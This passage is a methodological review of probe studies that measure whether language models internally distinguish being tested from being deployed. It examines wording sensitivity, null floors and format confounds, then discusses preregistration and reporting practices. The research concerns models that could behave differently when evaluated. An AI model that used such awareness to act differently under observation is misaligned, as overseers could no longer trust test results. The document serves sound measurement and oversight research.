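Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 but left it out of their main analysis. Its scores didn't rise with size, and its best probes were often in late layers. They linked this to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They disclosed the exclusion and put the Qwen results in an appendix.

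The exclusion is hard to defend because it depended partly on whether the family showed the trend under study. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, left out Pythia-1B because of how its developers built and released it. Chaudhary and colleagues also kept Gemma-3-27B, which they described as an outlier. Its best layer was layer 3, close to the layer 2 they found for Qwen2.5-32B.

Manek pointed out that the earlier evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, and ran two checks on the evaluation-awareness items themselves. The first gave each model the opening 60% of each of 50 items and compared its continuation with the real text. Overlap was low in every family, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second compared how well the models predicted the test items with how well they predicted other items from the same dataset. Every model predicted the test items less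 well, whereas memorisation should have made them easier to predict.

The overlap check is reasonable evidence against word-for-word memorisation. The prediction check is weaker because, as Noël notes, it compares multiple-choice questions with free-form text. Neither check rules out broader exposure to writing about AI testing, as Manek acknowledges.

### The same four models under 36 wordings

To test how much the result depends on the prompts that define the direction, Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gives 36 wordings. The task text after the introduction is identical throughout. Noël built a direction from each wording in each of the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, then scored all the directions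 on the same 400 items.

The three wordings below share one test introduction, the monitored trial, and differ only in the deployment introduction:

| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Live service called by an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
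| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent introduction would report that the signal strengthens with size, while one who chose the private chat would report that it weakens. The weakening trend comes entirely from the 0.5B model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of one another.

Across all 36 wordings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. The largest model scored highest under 14 wordings, and the smallest scored highest under 11.

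The wordings produce different directions as well as different scores. Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In ten models from four families, directions from the same wording but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

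This also matters for the decision to exclude Qwen. The smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 wordings. Noël argues that contamination is a property of the model, so its effect should appear under any wording. This isn't conclusive, because some directions may not pick up what a model learned from leaked test items. But high scores in small models are poor evidence of contamination if they disappear when the researcher rewrites an introduction.

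### Whether the spread is noise from four models

The wide range of correlations doesn't by itself show that wording matters. If four scores are independent normal noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely. Drawing 36 such correlations would usually give a range much like Noël's.

To check for noise from the test items, Noël split them into random halves 20 times and recalculated each wording's slope on both halves. The two sets of 36 slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Half the items give a noisier slope than the full set, so Noël used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability with all 400:

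$$\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{2\times0.776}{1+0.776}=0.874.$$

A wording that gives a rising trend on one half of the items therefore tends to give one on the other half too, which wouldn't happen if noise in the items determined the slopes.

However, both halves use the same four models. If the 3B model responds unusually strongly to one introduction for reasons unrelated to its size, it will do so on both halves, and the resulting slope will be just as reproducible as one caused by size. The figure of 0.874 is strong evidence that wordings rank these four models differently, but it can't show that the same slopes would appear in another set of four.

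Noël discloses a forking path in this analysis too. An early version required the signs of the slopes to agree on at least 75% of comparisons between halves, but they agreed on 70%. Noël then restricted the test to the steepest quarter of slopes, a cut-off chosen after seeing the results, and this changed the verdict. The final paper reports sign agreement only as a descriptive result and bases its conclusion on the reliability of the slopes, judged by the original reliability threshold.

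### Why more wordings help and more test items don't

Noël divided the variance in the scores among the models, the wordings, the test items and their interactions. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total.

That share includes variation that wouldn't affect a comparison, such as a wording that raises every model's score equally. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, provides a more suitable figure. Its coefficient $E\rho^2$ estimates how much of the variation relevant to ranking the models comes from lasting differences between them. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a conventional standard. With $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items,

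$$E\rho^2=\frac{v_m}{v_m+\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{v_w}{k}+\frac{v_i}{n}+\frac{v_r}{kn}.$$

Here $v_m$ is the variance between models and $\delta$ is the error in comparing them. Within $\delta$, $v_w$ measures how differently the models respond to the wordings, $v_i$ measures how differently they respond to the items, and the last term covers the remaining variation. The coefficient was 0.018 for one wording and one sample of items.

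The interaction between wording and model was 13.4 times as large as the one between items and model. With $v_m$ set to 1, Noël's results imply that $v_w$ is about 46 and $v_i$ about 3.4. If a study uses one wording, the coefficient can't exceed $1/47$, or 0.021, even with unlimited items, because adding items doesn't reduce the wording term. Unlimited wordings remove that term and raise the coefficient to 0.541. The remaining error fits a design with four blocks of items, so more items would help once there were many wordings.

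A low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean the probe is bad. If the four models had equal evaluation awareness, the coefficient would be close to zero for any probe. Averaged over all the wordings, their scores differ by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's published results. The figure of 0.018 shows that one wording can't rank these four models reliably, but it might rank models that differ more.

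Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine wordings to reach 0.80, assuming the real differences between models are as large as Manek's results suggest. A second model series, OLMo-2, gave an estimate of ten without that assumption.

Nine may still be too few, because Noël's 36 wordings reuse only 12 introductions. Treating the wordings as 36 separate draws inflates the coefficient for the full set from 0.257 to 0.629. An analysis that accounts for the reuse calls for 56 test introductions.

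### Choices that the written methods leave open

Noël also reconstructed the published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its written description. The versions differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts and which line endings the prompt file used. With these versions included, implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

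Some of that 27.5% matters only when comparing scores from different studies, because a change that shifts all models equally doesn't change the trend. But the choices also affected comparisons within a study, where the coefficient for comparing models ranged from 0.048 to 0.477 across nine versions.

The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* describes another such choice, which is when to tell the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues gave this instruction only while building the direction. According to the post, Chaudhary and colleagues also gave it during scoring. In the post's tests on Gemma 3, including the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC in the 1B model and raised it in the 4B model, where the best layer also moved from the first to one near the end. The instruction can therefore change how both the probe's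 strength and the depth of its best layer appear to vary with model size.

Chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins, also affect the score. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They used the developers' own template for each model, which is sensible but means that prompts to different families differ in form.

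### What a direction without meaning scores

A null floor for this probe is the score of a direction that carries no information about testing. Noël constructs such directions from the published prompt pairs by randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for pair $i$, the new direction is

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a_i-b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. Repeating the whole search over layers with 200 such directions, much as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, gives an average floor and its spread.

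Noël applied the test to Manek's scores for the same four Qwen models. Manek's released notebook contains two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël calculated a floor for each. The meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

- For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, below both floors (0.220 and 0.203).
- For the 0.5B model, the published score was 0.211. It was about two standard deviations above the floor in one format (0.148) and barely above it in the other (0.206).

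One model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations in the first format, and two other models did so in the second. These scores are weak evidence that the models have the information, but they don't show that the models lack it.

Nguyen and colleagues had reported a much lower control AUROC of 0.517 for random directions. They kept the control at the same layer as the real probe, while Noël repeated the search over layers. Averaging AUROCs before taking the distance from 0.5 can also make random directions look closer to chance than they are. Two random directions with AUROCs of 0.35 and 0.65 average 0.50, but each is 0.15 away from 0.5.

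Random directions can separate the classes because the two kinds of test item look so different. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it separated held-out items with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for text length. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated the testing class, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Unlike the probe, the classifier learned from labelled test items, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a probe could separate these items well by detecting multiple-choice format, without detecting any representation of being tested.

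*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) provides direct evidence that probes can behave this way. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then rewrote chat requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. When the training data included both formats in both classes, this error rate fell to 7.2%. That probe had seen other rewritten requests during training, so this result doesn't show that it would work on a new format.

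The problem also affects probes for refusal, whose test set contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. Word counts separated these items too, with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël ran the floor test on probes for both concepts, only three of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the floor by two standard deviations.

### What survives of the published claims

Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation remains after the one correction Noël could apply, which subtracts the part of each score that comes from picking the best of many layers. Noël estimated this part at 30% of the reported score for the median model, but it hardly rose with model size, so subtracting it only lowered the correlation from 0.600 to 0.561.

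Label-swapped directions would be a stronger test because they also measure how much of a score comes from differences in the form of the test items. That test would require the original prompt sets and new runs of all 15 models, the largest with 70B parameters. Until it is run, the upward trend across those models stands, although it could reflect differences between families or a growing sensitivity to format.

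Two of the score files that Noël examined also have their layer and item axes swapped relative to the others. Reading these two files as stored reproduces the published figure, but swapping their axes to match the other files does not. The sign of the published trend depends on which reading is right. Noël contacted both sets of authors and takes no position on which it is. Neither group appears to have replied publicly, and Chaudhary and colleagues' forum post about their study predates the reanalysis.

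Noël judges Manek's claim about depth "not identified", meaning the method can't determine whether the peak moved. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the least stable one, because the profiles are nearly flat near their peaks.

This is a good reason not to rely on a single best layer, but the shift may still be real. Manek's Qwen peaks move by about 95% of the network's depth, more than the peak moved in any one model under resampling. Noël reports the spread within each model but doesn't report how often the late-to-early order remains when all the models are resampled together.

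Noël also attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to wording. The results from the 36 wordings show that wording could produce either sign, but not that it caused this disagreement. Both teams built their directions from Nguyen and colleagues' 203 questions, so they didn't choose different contrasting questions. The teams studied different models, and Noël accepts that their slopes were never directly comparable. Differences in the surrounding instructions may also have contributed.

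### How far Noël's result reaches

The main analysis covers four models from one series, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating differences between models. Noël repeated it on two more series:

| Series | Models | Range of correlations | Positive | Variance from models | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
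| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The first coefficient differs from the earlier 0.018 because Noël calculated it using a slightly different convention. Both signs appear in every series, but by this measure a single wording is about 20 times as reliable for OLMo-2 as for Qwen2.5. OLMo-2's coefficient is still far below 0.80.

Most wordings also give a rising trend in all three series. In Qwen3, normal noise would produce a correlation of +0.999 or higher under any of the 36 wordings less than once in 10,000 tries. The most negative correlation, −0.622, could easily arise by chance with only six models. There is therefore better evidence that wording can change the strength of the trend than that it can produce a real decline in every series.

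The choice of models affects the coefficients too. In an analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparisons that generalise across families was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. Noël declined to treat this as an improvement, because all the SmolLM2 models are below 2B parameters and the analysis can't separate the effect of their family from the effect of their size.

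Another limit is that one researcher designed all 36 wordings, so they are not a random sample of the prompts researchers use. How much variance wording explains depends partly on how diverse these wordings are. Each one is also a paragraph describing a situation, whereas the published probes used short questions with opposite answers.

That difference affects the advice about sample size. In Noël's design, a direction built from one task text has a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. With the question pairs that Manek used, it is only 0.14. Adding question pairs should therefore make the published direction more stable, even though adding task texts does little for Noël's.

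Researchers do vary their prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 prompt pairs that present the same task either as a request for help or as a test. Nguyen and colleagues' six prompt sets gave best AUROCs that differed by 0.187 in one model, more than the 0.102 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of Manek's six Qwen models. The variation is therefore not just a product of Noël's wordings, though they may exaggerate it.

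### Asking the models directly

Researchers can also measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a text comes from a test. This avoids the choice of direction and layer, but it measures what the model reports rather than what a probe can detect in its activations.

Probe scores and accuracy on direct questions can trend differently with size in the same models. When Manek asked the six Qwen models directly, the rank correlation between accuracy and size was +0.60, compared with −0.09 for the probe. In Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 77% in the 2B model to 51% in the 27B model, and the probe score also fell. Each model answered only one version of the question, so wording could matter here as well.

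In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify conversations as evaluation or deployment. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning made a larger difference, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. A researcher who compares a mix of base and tuned models could easily mistake that effect for an effect of size.

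Format affected these answers too. Nayan and colleagues repeated the task with Devbunova's prompts, which include benchmark and casual formats in both classes, so format no longer indicated the correct answer. The AUROC of the tuned Gemma 2 9B model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, leaving both at about chance.

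## Reporting a comparison so that others can judge it

Noël could re-examine the two studies of evaluation awareness only because both teams had released their score files and prompt sets. A plot of peak scores against model size would not have been enough to calculate a null floor. Most of the practices that make such checks possible take little effort compared with running the models, and each guards against a particular kind of false trend.

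### Before the run: a dated plan

Preregistration means putting a plan on record before seeing the results it covers. For a cross-scale claim, the plan should name the trend statistic and its predicted direction, list the admitted specifications, and give rules for excluding models, prompt pairs and failed runs. Short and colleagues recommend also recording how the researcher found and sorted the options and will summarise the results.

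A plan written in advance guards against trends that appear because someone chose a layer rule or dropped a model family after seeing the scores. An exclusion rule in that plan would have required the team that left Qwen 2.5 out of its main analysis to decide before knowing that Qwen's scores didn't rise with size.

Naming the direction also makes small samples more useful. With four models, a two-sided permutation test can't reach p = 0.05, but a one-sided test can, because a perfect ordering in the predicted direction would arise by chance only one time in 24 (p = 0.042).

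Recent studies show what makes a plan credible:

- **Pass marks.** For *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers wrote a short plan for each model, with the layers to test, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. They used the held-out data once and reported the misses.
- **A date that others can check.** The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a published hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. But only a private repository records when the researchers froze it, so readers can check the text and not the date. A public registry or archive solves this.
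- **A lock in the code.** In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the software refused to open the sealed test sets unless the plan was on file and unmodified.

Without such a lock, researchers may see results earlier than they intended. The plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) was to keep results hidden until all 60 training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. The researchers had therefore seen outcomes before they corrected an error in a denominator and reached their verdict. They disclosed this and reported that they had not changed the protocol in response to the outcomes, but readers have to take their word for it.

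The plan should also allow for inconclusive results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as passed or failed. In a comparison across model sizes, a specification that leaves the smallest model with no prompt pairs should be reported as unscoreable.

According to *Reproducibility* (2025), preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. AI research venues did not require it when that paper appeared.

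### Model families held back for confirmation

A researcher who has tried many analyses on one model family can test the one they chose on a family they haven't examined. The strongest version of this test uses models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use language models to label data. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released.

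Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, models used food diaries to judge which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, and the second day did about half the time. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models.

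A combination that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered run, six of seven false results disappeared.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, the share of all usable combinations of model and settings that gave a false result. In the diary task, false results carried over 27% of the time against a baseline of about 24%, so tuning on the earlier model gave almost no advantage on the next. In the review task, 26% carried over against a baseline of about 12%, so some of the advantage may have remained, although this rests on six cases. The protocol seems to remove much of the benefit of tuning without making false results rare. The diary threshold was also lenient, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads 31% of the time.

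The median wait for the next model was about ten days. Interpretability researchers would usually wait longer because they need open weights at several sizes. They can hold back an existing model family instead, but this protects less well if they already know what others have found in it. Holding one back also leaves fewer families for exploration.

A held-back family protects against chance and selective choice, but a biased procedure will usually give the same false trend in the new family.

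### In the results

| What to report | False trend it helps to expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The trend under every specification | One that depends on a particular prompt, metric or filter | Little, if specifications share model runs |
| Discarded pairs and failed specifications at each size | One caused by different prompts surviving at different sizes | A few counts |
| Raw effects and baselines beside ratios | One caused by a changing denominator | Two more columns |
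| A null floor for each model, from the same layer search | One caused by deeper models having more chances of a high score | Hundreds of rescorings, mostly on saved activations |
| How often each layer is the peak when items are resampled | A shift in depth caused by a flat or two-peaked profile | About a thousand rescorings |

Researchers should report the spread of the null floor, because a score just above its average may still be noise. The main text should also include specifications that gave awkward results.

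### On release

Other researchers need the score of every item at every layer, the exact prompts, the code and the version of each model. With these they can apply another layer rule, metric or null without repeating the study, and find unreported choices. Noël matched the published scores of three of four models to within 0.002, but only after working out three conventions missing from the description.

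The files are usually small. Scores for 400 items, 36 layers, 36 prompt wordings and four models come to about 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes. Licences can be a bigger obstacle to sharing than file size. Noël's repository leaves out the text of the benchmark items, so anyone repeating the scoring has to get it from the original source.

### Mahale's acceptance rule

Reporting every specification leaves the reader to decide how much agreement is enough. Mahale proposes a rule for this, written for the technical documents that the EU AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. The analyst lists the defensible options with a citation for each, and publishes code that turns each result into a claim. If $n_c$ specifications lead to claim $c$ and $N$ specifications lead to any claim, the share of the most common claim is

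$$\pi^*=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

The claim passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$. At a tolerance of 0.20, for example, at least 80% of specifications must agree. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, only 41% agreed. With the simplest wording, which allowed only two possible claims, 73% agreed, so the claim still failed.

The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right, but its result depends on which analyses the researcher includes. In the example grid, 34 of 54 analyses (63%) support the claim that "the effect grows with size", and the claim fails at 0.20. Suppose the researcher adds three slightly different versions of the one filter that gave only positive trends, and each version adds 18 more positive trends. Now 88 of 108 analyses (81%) support the claim, and it passes with no new evidence.

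The share of the most common claim also depends on how claims are worded and which specifications are discarded. A claim about direction alone has only two possible values, so the more common one always has a share of at least 50%. $N$ excludes specifications that produce no claim. Mahale's most common claim covered 41% of the specifications that gave a result but 20% of all those run. Mahale's protocol requires analysts to report the discard rate, although the rule itself doesn't use it.

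A false claim can have a $\pi^*$ of 1 if every specification shares a bias, such as patching only one layer at a time. Agreement that means little can also pass. The hurricane-name analysis would pass at a tolerance of 0.05, and Mahale's large random circuits would pass at any tolerance.

The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting claims than for accepting them. If a claim fails, that is a sign that one specification can't represent the rest, provided they all address the same question. Passing means little unless there is also a null test and the claimant didn't tailor the set of options. For comparisons across sizes, it makes sense to apply the rule separately to each group of specifications that address the same question.

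### Evidence on whether these practices work

The largest recent test of analytical robustness comes from social science. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026, *Nature*) took one claim from each of 100 published papers. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each claim, producing 504 reanalyses in total.

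Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Effect sizes were less consistent, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the spread, since analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to agree with the original results. Study design may matter more. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational data. A comparison of released models resembles an observational study, because developers change other things along with size.

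The agreement rates are only a rough guide to other fields. The analysts chose which studies to work on and could read the original papers, which may have made them more likely to use the published method. The project also left out papers whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find something new.

Aczel and colleagues suggest that preregistration would reduce the inflation of effect sizes but leave most of the disagreement between methods, because committing to one analysis in advance doesn't make it better than the others. Their study didn't test this. The average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, which could mean that the original authors favoured analyses with larger effects, that the reanalysts favoured smaller ones, or both.

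Short and colleagues take a similar view. They cite evidence that preregistration with a detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant), but note that it doesn't show whether a result would survive other choices. A multiverse analysis can test that, but without a plan, the researcher can still choose which analyses to include after seeing the results. Aczel and colleagues also warn against "blanket rules" for combining results from different analyses, which applies to any fixed tolerance.

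Bell and Kampman describe a journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after it began awarding badges for openness. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the findings became more reliable. None of this evidence comes from interpretability, where the main argument for these practices is that reanalyses have found errors.

### A call for auditable interpretability

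Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that individual papers can't settle such problems alone. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations (a kind of abstract multiplication). A third study found that both were partly right but their methods made their results incomparable.

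A proposed public platform would let researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

One example of an audit uses an invented study of a model that flags heart attack symptoms. The auditors hold the model version fixed, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main plots on new data. They find no problems until they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When they use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, so they reject the central claim until someone repeats the study.

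The example shows how a result can be reproducible and still depend on one metric, although the disagreement alone doesn't show that logit difference is the right metric. The audit also examines only one model. In a comparison across sizes, the auditors would have to check whether each answer changes with model size, for example whether the corrupted prompts disrupt small models more than large ones.

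Some critics say that the field is too young for standards or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that waiting would leave a larger, more varied literature to organise later. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Thomas and colleagues are more sceptical of checklists, because checklists rely on researchers to report their own conduct. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on users they haven't yet recruited.

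### A one-page model report

This report describes an invented study. The team explored family A, then tested the resulting claim on family B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On questions about capital cities, patching the attention outputs of the middle half of the layers at the final token raises the logit difference more in larger models |
| Plan | Public registry, 2 March 2026; first run on family B, 9 March |
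| Models | Family A, six sizes, exploratory; family B, four sizes, confirmatory. One training run per size. Family B was already public, but nobody on the team had run it |
| Trend statistic | Rank correlation with non-embedding parameters; predicted direction, positive |
| Main specification | All pairs, first prompt template, layers from 0.25 to 0.75 of depth |
| Specifications | 2 layer bands × 2 kinds of corrupted prompt × 3 templates × 3 pair filters = 36 |
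| Main result | +1.0 in family B, one-sided p = 0.042 |
| All results | Family B: 30 of 36 positive. All pairs, 12 of 12; pairs that all models answer correctly, 12 of 12; each model's correct pairs, 6 of 12 |
| Exclusions | 12 of 512 pairs, because their answers were not single tokens in family B; no failed specifications |
| Changes to the plan | None |
| Exploratory result | The single layer with the largest effect sits earlier in larger models, but this order appears in only 58% of resamples |
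| Release | Effects for every pair and layer, both answers' logits, prompts, code, model versions |

| Family B, main specification | 1B | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered correctly, of 500 | 210 | 335 | 420 | 465 |
| Gap between clean and corrupted runs, in logits | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Effect of the patch, in logits | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Effect of a patch from an unrelated pair | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
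| Effect as a share of the gap | 30% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

The second table shows that the effect grows in logits, even after subtracting the effect of an unrelated patch, but shrinks as a share of the gap. The claim is therefore about how much support the layers add, and it would be wrong to say that larger models "rely more" on them. The split among the filters shows what to investigate next. The study can't separate parameter count from other differences between the four models, and its p-value would rise to at least 0.08 if any two neighbouring sizes swapped places.

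A researcher with limited resources can test one family, fix a main specification in advance, and then change one choice at a time. For the 54-specification grid, this takes eight analyses: the main one, two other layer rules, one other position, two other metrics and two other filters. This approach will miss cases where two choices matter only in combination. The report should still include the date of the plan, the number of pairs kept at each size, raw effects with their baselines, one null floor per model, and the prompts and scores. Researchers can often run more analyses than this in probe studies. Noël's main results, from ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

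### Exploratory and confirmatory claims

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and a strict plan could commit researchers to a poor method before they understand the model. Bell and Kampman acknowledge a debate over whether preregistration suits computational research. They suggest registering the procedure for choosing settings, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the final test.

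Only a confirmatory claim, such as "this effect grows with size in models of this kind", needs the full set of practices. An exploratory claim, such as "in these five models, the best layer was earlier in the larger ones", needs a description of what else the researchers tried and enough released data for others to follow it up, but it doesn't need a plan or a held-back model family. It shouldn't come with a p-value that assumes only one analysis was possible.

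One paper can report both preregistered analyses and others. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists its preregistered analyses with their decision rules and outcomes, including "not shown" and "not resolved", and lists the other analyses separately. Researchers can also submit a registered report, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments begin and the journal publishes the result whatever the outcome. Feedback at that stage is especially useful when each specification must run on a 70B model.

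The objection is strongest when a mechanism appears in only one available model family. Researchers then need another family or new training runs to confirm the trend, but they can publish it as exploratory in the meantime.
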